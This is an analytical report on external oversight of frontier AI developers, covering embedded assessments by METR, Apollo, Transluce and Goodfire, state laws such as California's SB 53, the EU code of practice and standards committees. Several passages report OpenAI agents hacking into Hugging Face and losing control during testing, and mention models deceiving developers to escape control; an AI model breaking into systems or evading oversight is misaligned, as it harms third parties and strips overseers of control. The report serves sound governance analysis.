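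Under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require cuts only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

The assessment of research speed began in August, before that announcement, and Anthropic had broader rights over it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know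 roughly what was removed, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

Redactions had mattered much less in March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR examined five redactions, four of them made to protect intellectual property, and concluded that publishing the material would have disadvantaged Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. Redaction is a harder problem when the subject is how fast a company is improving its models, because the best evidence about the danger is also a trade secret.

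Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job, and points out that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives.

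METR has since published a disagreement with Anthropic on an important question, which counts against the idea that it is too close to criticise the company. Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for faster AI research. We don't know whether METR's work influenced that decision. The point about staffing is fair, since the equivalent of two and a half full-time people carried out the assessment over eleven weeks, with about 15 interviews. The point about authority is even stronger, because nothing in the arrangement obliges Anthropic to keep METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

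### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. OpenAI chose them and agreed a separate scope with each. It can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

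Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published detailed terms for its pilot assessment with OpenAI. From early December, its staff will spend six weeks examining the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce must ask OpenAI for any further access, but it will publicly report which requests the company refused.

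| | Reformed audits in Gujarat | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | A random draw | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays | A common fund | METR took no fee for its first assessment; Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| What the auditor can see | The plant's emissions, measured on site | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | A handful of models, selected tests, and records of earlier test and training runs |
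| What the company can keep from the public | Little: the report goes to the regulator, whatever the plant thinks of it | Narrow categories under the October terms; any non-public information in the November assessment | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI |

The restriction on internal models could keep some of the most important findings from the public. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and Transluce could not publish its results on a model like that. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. The committee may act on them, but outsiders could not tell which findings it had decided to ignore.

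*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger pilot by Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months to study whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether models have tried to do so inside the company, and whether anyone could tell from the models' reasoning.

Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), do not let OpenAI redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. They are more restrictive about what Apollo can publish from conversations. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a team ignored a warning about a model, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits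 Apollo's conclusions.

Apollo's staff may also speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. The interview studies suggest that these limits matter because staff who know about a problem often lack the power to fix it and may not want their employer to learn that they told someone.

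OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but says it does not meet Altman's promise.

The other two assessors have different jobs. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Its work may overlap enough with Apollo's for each to partly check the other. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such advice could make the models safer, but it doesn't tell the public whether they are safe.

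### Assigning assessors at random

None of these arrangements assigns auditors at random, as in Gujarat, but Anthropic has proposed doing so. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five developers and found that Anthropic's had the most detail on keeping assessors independent, including random assignment. OpenAI wants every state AI law to require independent audits, Google would use established audit firms, and Meta's statement does not mention external audits.

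Drawing assessors at random would stop a developer from picking a friendly one or dropping a critical one. Suppose the pool has five qualified groups and each developer draws one every year. A group that publishes a damaging report still has a one-in-five chance of returning to the same developer the next year, and the developer cannot reduce that chance. The developer could still offer jobs to the group's staff or other contracts to its managers. OpenAI's protocol partly addresses this problem by covering disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

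The pool may be too small for the draw to work well. A group that specialises in biological weapons can't replace one that reads a model's internal activity, and a draw among one or two specialists is hardly random. Someone would also have to run the draw, collect the money and decide who qualifies. If the developers did this jointly, they would regain some of the influence the draw was meant to remove.

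Gujarat also had a regulator that received every report and could close a plant. Honest audits probably reduced pollution because plant owners expected the regulator to act on them. METR and OpenAI's assessors can warn the public, and Transluce can raise concerns with a board committee, but none of them can stop a release. If a developer disagrees with an embedded assessor, it can publish a reply and go ahead anyway, unless a law gives someone else the power to decide.

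## How company frameworks became the content of laws and codes

California and the European Union now give public authorities some power over frontier safety frameworks. Both took the basic design, capability thresholds with matching safeguards, from the companies. They differ over what must happen when the safeguards aren't good enough and who decides that.

### From Anthropic's policy to California's statute

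The idea of a company framework went from one company's policy to law in about two years. The table traces it through Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, companies' promises in Seoul, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full.

| | Thresholds | If safeguards fall short | What changed |
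|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Safety levels based on a model's dangerous abilities, with measures for each | Anthropic pauses training, delays release, or both | Starting point |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Each company says when a risk would be "intolerable" | The company does not develop or deploy the model "at all" | Kept the duty to stop and extended it to 16 companies |
| EU code, July 2025 | "Measurable" tiers of risk, normally based on a model's abilities | The developer goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable | Tightened the thresholds and named four risks to assess; dropped full publication |
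| SB 53, September 2025 | "Thresholds used by the large frontier developer" | The developer describes how it reviews its safeguards when deciding on release | Made publication and compliance compulsory; dropped the duty to stop |

SB 53 therefore doesn't require developers to promise to stop, which was the most demanding part of the original idea. If a developer's framework includes that promise, California can fine the developer for breaking it. Four leading developers have since weakened their promises, which leaves California less to enforce.

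The California legislature acknowledged the companies' influence on SB 53, which a similar design alone would not prove. It wrote in the bill's findings that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public. The companies did not sponsor the bill, but three advocacy groups are listed as its sources in California Legislature (2025): Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

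Lawmakers also changed what counts as a catastrophe. Anthropic's 2023 policy defined it as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. If a model acting without human supervision attacked a hospital's computers and seriously injured 60 patients, this would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but not under Anthropic's original definition.

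### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Large frontier developers, those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have the heaviest duties. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents, publish basic information about new models and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

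A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. It must review the framework every year. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved.

SB 53 also requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but it names no standard that the developer must meet. Because the clause includes industry consensus, the companies' shared practices can become a benchmark for each company's framework.

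SB 53 can make voluntary federal guidance binding on developers that choose to follow it. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, can designate a federal guidance document whose reporting requirements are about as strict as the state's or stricter. A developer may then choose to follow that document instead, but if it fails to meet the document's requirements, it violates SB 53.

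Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These documents will not be public, but the Office will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents starting in January 2027.

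Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or report required information, makes a prohibited misleading statement, or breaks its own framework. The law also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report serious dangers or violations.

### What California leaves to the developer

SB 53 is a form of enforced self-regulation, since California can punish a developer for breaking rules the developer wrote itself. But it omits the approval step in Ayres and Braithwaite's original design, so no official has to agree that a framework is good enough before it takes effect.

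This can put a careful company at greater legal risk than a careless one. Suppose one developer sets its threshold at the point where a model helps 10% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task, and another sets its threshold at 50%. Without adding safeguards, both release models that help 30% of novices. California could fine the first developer for breaking its framework, but the second would have followed its own.

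The developer can also change the threshold, and SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification. On a plain reading, a company could relax a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 2 March, and disclose and justify the change at the end of the month. It would have to publish its risk assessment with the model, so an attentive reader might notice the change earlier, but SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop the release.

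The fines may be too small to affect a major release. If breaking its framework earned a developer an extra $50 million, and the state had a 50% chance of finding out, the Attorney General would have to prove more than 100 separate violations for the expected fines to exceed the gain. Bad publicity and legal costs would add to the deterrent, but the statute does not scale fines with the company's revenue.

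Violations are also hard to find. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable. Singer and colleagues defend letting companies design their own practices while the government checks their claims, partly because this produces evidence for later laws. But they think California needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller information on serious incidents.

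A model can break into another company's computers without triggering a report under SB 53, California's AI safety law. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the incidents that must be reported involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The other kind is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

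OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 18 November, his office announced further steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

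### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter than California's SB 53 but ended up close to it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the changes a substantial overhaul that brought the Act close to SB 53.

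From 1 January 2027, New York too will require large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks. It will also require incident reports within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final Act drops the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts and lowers the fines. The legislature had wanted maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final Act sets them at $1 million and $3 million.

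But New York gave a public body more power. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will pay assessments that fund the oversight. The office could use its rulemaking power to make the requirements more specific without another statute, although it has yet to show how it will use that power.

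In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The audits start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers will choose and pay their auditors, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the reforms there.

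### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that such models could cause across the EU. It presumes that a model poses such risks if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act gives little detail on how to assess these risks, so the European Commission brought experts together to draft a code.

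Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the text between autumn 2024 and July 2025. About 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on the drafts. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access. The developers did have more opportunity to influence the text than most participants.

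The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Their developers must address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each systemic risk, a developer must normally define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explain why it considers a given level of risk acceptable. Developers must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

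By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. Mistral signed even though it never published the framework it promised in Seoul. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The code requires developers to give their full frameworks to the Commission's AI Office. They may need to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to reduce systemic risks, so the regulator may learn much more than the public.

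Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must meet the underlying duties whether or not they sign. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act until a harmonised standard is available, though it doesn't get the presumption of conformity that comes with following such a standard. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign must prove compliance in some other way and can expect more questions.

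The Commission gained enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

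These powers address the main weakness of SB 53. A developer in Europe still proposes its own thresholds and is the first to judge whether a risk is acceptable, but the Commission can reject that judgement. Whether it does will depend on its staff and its willingness to confront large companies. In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt warn that developers' wide discretion and their part in writing standards could weaken the limits on AI agents. They also doubt that governments have enough technical expertise. But they find that the code requires extensive measures against misuse, which the Act itself gives relatively little attention.

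### How older laws can reach company promises

A promise can also have legal consequences even when no AI law mentions it. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to stronger internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But if a company falsely told customers it was keeping such a commitment, a state could still treat the statement as deceptive.

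California is now testing this approach. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and its caption does not cite SB 53. Bonta alleges OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring while breaking its own internal policies. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

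The older laws give the state some advantages over SB 53. Under the unfair competition law, California doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, only that its statements were likely to mislead the public. SB 53 excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Bonta is also asking for a court order that would change OpenAI's conduct, while SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for fines.

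OpenAI has replied that it is working on the problem and that the case concerns something "every major AI lab" faces, according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026). The allegations remain unproven. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If he is right, even an official who can demand documents can struggle to learn what happened inside a developer.

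Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, had sued OpenAI earlier, in late September, in the San Francisco Superior Court. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system without permission. LASST also cites a law, in force since January 2026, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. It wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

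The two cases would affect company principles differently. A developer could not avoid a case like LASST's by deleting its safety policy, because LASST's argument doesn't depend on any promise by OpenAI. Bonta's deception argument is based on what OpenAI told the public, so if he wins, other companies may keep their promises more carefully or make fewer of them.

Contracts can make a company's promises enforceable, but they can also weaken public rules. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so the developer and the agency could override some protections that the legislature intended for everyone.

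### Did lawmakers adopt tested practices or freeze them?

Company frameworks may have helped lawmakers by giving them rules that developers had already tried. In the think-tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. A legislature that invented its own thresholds in 2023 might well have chosen bad ones. Requiring developers to publish their methods lets a legislature compare those methods before deciding which to mandate.

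But this may also have fixed the law at what companies were already doing. The proposals that lawmakers dropped and the provisions that had no equivalent in company frameworks are useful evidence of whether it did.

| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of severe harm | Newsom vetoed it in SB 1047, California's 2024 bill; New York removed it from the RAISE Act |
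| Compulsory outside audits | Vetoed with SB 1047 and dropped from drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act; Illinois adopted them |
| Power for a public authority to make further rules | Dropped from SB 53; included in New York's final Act |
| Incident reports to the government | Adopted in all three states and the EU code |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Adopted in SB 53; dropped in New York |

The provisions that survived most easily require companies to disclose information. Provisions that would have let outsiders check a company's work or overrule its decisions fared much worse. The bans on unreasonably risky releases are the clearest example, because they would have let a court decide that a model was too dangerous even if it met every threshold in its developer's framework.

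Industry pressure was part of the reason. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied them. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* (Andrews) attributes New York's changes to a clash between the industry and sponsors who wanted stronger rules. But companies can oppose bad proposals as well as good ones, so their opposition doesn't prove that a law would have worked.

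Newsom gave a different reason for lighter rules. When he vetoed SB 1047, he asked for an approach based on evidence about how AI was developing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025). He then convened the experts behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended trusting companies but verifying their claims. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, drew on the report for SB 53. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the expert group, has since moved to Anthropic. His move shows how small the pool of experts is, but not that Anthropic influenced the report.

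Developers had used frameworks for two years when SB 53 passed, so companies knew they could write and update them. But there was little public evidence that the frameworks had prevented harm or even stopped a release, which weakens the argument that lawmakers adopted tested practices.

Company practice may have influenced the laws' scope as much as their requirements. Frontier safety frameworks mainly concern catastrophes, and SB 53 does too, although it defines them more broadly. This focus helps explain why California's reporting rules did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. The EU code, by contrast, requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, generally within five days of learning about them. It is less clear how that duty applies to an unreleased experimental model.

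Later laws suggest that company practice did not fix the law permanently. Illinois adopted audits less than a year after California declined to, New York gave an agency the power to make rules, and California began work on tougher standards after the attack. Company frameworks seem to have given lawmakers a starting point that was politically easy to pass, but it took stricter governments and a serious incident to move beyond it.

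### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has also tried to write the law more directly. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the federal government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

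These figures match California's, but SB 53 uses them to decide which risks a developer must plan for, while Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when the government could intervene. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the danger was imminent, and no other agency could suspend a model. Imminent danger could be hard to prove for a model that might escape control, since the government would need to understand the danger before the model escaped.

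The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. A single federal rule could save developers from following several slightly different ones, but it could also remove Illinois' audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report imminent risks within 72 hours. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI objected that, without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The false audits in Gujarat support this concern.

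Critics compared Anthropic's draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim wrote in the publication Transformer that the draft was weaker because evaluators could certify themselves and the government would find it much harder to block a model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

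The draft is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic has said elsewhere. The company has proposed assigning assessors at random, and six weeks after the leak Amodei suggested that a federal body could decide when developers must pause. A company may reasonably circulate a modest bill because it thinks a stronger one would fail. But lawmakers who received the draft privately could have wrongly assumed that a safety-minded developer would accept nothing stronger.

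Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The rewrite would address the objection about overriding the states, but not Hashim's complaints about evaluators and the government's power to block a dangerous model.

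## Who writes formal AI standards, and what companies supply to them

Companies can influence a law after legislators have passed it. The AI Act requires high-risk systems, including some used in education and employment, to have proper risk management, suitable data and human oversight, but it leaves most of the technical detail to standards committees. ISO and IEC run the main international committee on AI, SC 42. CEN and CENELEC set up its European counterpart, JTC 21, in June 2021. Company employees sit on both committees and can introduce their employers' own rules there.

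### From proposal to publication

A project in SC 42 usually begins when a national standards body proposes it. The other national bodies vote on whether to take it on, and enough of them must promise to send experts. Those experts write the draft in a working group. The convenor, who leads the group, has a lot of influence because they judge whether it has reached consensus. The national bodies then comment on the draft and vote on the final text.

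JTC 21 works in much the same way, but when a standard is meant to support a law, the European Commission starts and ends the process.

| Step | SC 42 | JTC 21, for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A national body proposes a project and the others vote on it | The Commission requests standards from CEN and CENELEC |
| Drafting | Experts in a working group | Experts in a working group, with Commission officials observing |
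| Comments | National bodies comment on the draft | National bodies run a public enquiry |
| Approval | National bodies vote | National bodies normally hold a formal vote, then the Commission reviews the text |
| Legal effect | None, unless a law or contract refers to the standard | Firms that follow the standard get a presumption that they meet the law |

The European Commission made its request in May 2023 and revised it in 2025. In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. These officials explain the law to the experts but do not write the standards or vote on them. The Commission can refuse to endorse a finished standard that falls short of the AI Act, and the European Parliament and member states can object to one it has endorsed.

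A company gets a seat by joining a national standards body, usually for a fee, and asking to take part in its AI committee. A multinational can do this in every country where it has a branch. Experts or their employers typically cover the costs of attending, which a large technology company can afford more easily than a charity. One expert from a non-profit said it took nine months to get access to the documents, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025).

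EU law also provides for four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, but they cannot vote. The EU helps fund their work. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents workers, receives an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, of which AI is only one part.

Outsiders see little of this work while it is under way. Participants should not share working documents, and their code of conduct restricts them from revealing who else took part. The public can comment on a draft during the enquiry but cannot see the minutes of the meetings that produced it. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) is one regular public source of news, and had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman.

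Standards bodies usually sell the finished texts. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that the ruling applies only once it has endorsed a standard, so drafts can stay confidential while outsiders could still influence them.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about this secrecy. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision from 25 November, found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies to be more open. The Commission had rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups. Those rules would keep AI providers off the committee, and the Commission thinks the committee needs their expertise.

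### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory made its own. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee, then added a few from other posts and conference pages. By January 2025 they had found 143 people.

| Employer | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
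| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one person on the committee. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four.

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the 143 people the researchers found, but the true share could be quite different. The Commission said that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, the researchers missed 57, and the business share would be between 39% and 68%, depending on how many of those 57 worked for companies or consultancies. Consultants may be more eager than civil servants to list their membership online, because it could bring them clients, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who does so.

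In its first response, the Commission accepted that industry was in the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical work. It also said that civil society had many more experts on this committee than on those for other safety laws.

A March 2025 questionnaire, sent to JTC 21 members by its group on inclusiveness, gave a different result from the earlier count. According to the European Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The results are behind a login, so the public cannot check how many people answered or who counted as independent. That classification could matter a lot, because the business share in the earlier count would have fallen from 55% to 38% if all 24 consultants had called themselves independent.

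Neither count measures influence over the text. An official active in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people there followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. If most of those five work for large companies, the committee's overall balance is a poor guide to who shapes the drafts.

Counting participants can also miss coordination between them. One expert described people from seven countries making similar points in a meeting, which looked like consensus until the expert learned that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation's leader has to present the position its national committee agreed on, but can help shape that position beforehand.

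But other groups hold some of the influential posts. The organisation for small businesses leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important for the AI Act. Consumer representatives have experts in every working group.

Company principles can get into a standard during drafting, according to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time. Drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, and a company can send in its internal policy. "Those who already have a policy can set the frame," he said. Companies have a practical reason to do this, because a standard that resembles their existing policy will be cheaper to follow.

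The best way to measure this influence would be to compare each company's proposals with the final text, but outsiders cannot do this because the drafts and comments are confidential.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The best-documented dispute over company influence concerns ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 developed and ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its work on AI. The organisation must have an AI policy, assess risks, consider how its systems could affect people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that it meets these requirements. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certification.

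The certificate applies to the organisation's management system. It does not show that a particular model is safe, because the organisation largely decides for itself how much risk to accept.

Suppose two firms each sell a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The first allows at most one dangerous answer in 10,000, and its tests find one in 20,000. The second allows one in 100, and its tests find one in 200. Both firms have written down their limits, run the tests, put someone in charge and kept good records, so both can get a certificate, even though in a million answers the first chatbot would give about 50 dangerous ones and the second about 5,000.

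A third firm might have a safer chatbot than the other two but fail the audit because it kept no records. The auditor could object to the second firm if it ignored its own limit or had never considered the effects on patients. But the standard sets no maximum rate of dangerous answers that the auditor could apply to all three. California's SB 53 similarly lets developers choose their own limits.

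An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 said that large American technology companies wanted Europe to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems have a quality management system. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard in SC 42 and was also the editor of JTC 21's work on the same subject.

JTC 21 has good reasons to consider international standards. Its official remit includes doing so, according to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, and a company that sells worldwide would rather follow one standard than several. About 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's are direct adoptions of international ones.

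But ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the AI Act. The Act regulates products, while the standard is about organisations. The Act also addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO's concept of risk covers risks to the organisation. Some experts feared that under ISO's definition a firm could weigh harm to people's rights against its own opportunities and profits. The Commission concluded that the standard was unsuitable for this part of the Act.

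JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what it could and changing the rest. The companies didn't get the outcome they had pushed for, but they supplied a starting point for the European text. The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

### Late standards and new deadlines

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025. That February, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including the level of detail in the technical requirements. In October 2025, the draft on quality management became the first to reach public enquiry. That month, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let delayed standards skip the separate formal vote if national bodies approved them at the enquiry stage. This saves time by removing one of the checks on the text. By February 2026, nearly three years after its first request, the Commission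 had not endorsed any harmonised standards for the AI Act.

The EU therefore postponed the duties that the standards were meant to support. Most requirements for high-risk systems had been due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, five weeks before the first original deadline.

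One reason for the delay is that the committee has to settle questions that legislators left open. The two banks in the earlier example had incompatible ideas of fairness, and in a standard on bias the committee may have to choose between such ideas or let each firm choose. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of European standards bodies, says that the committee may lack the legitimacy to decide by itself, but may never finish if it waits for everyone to agree.

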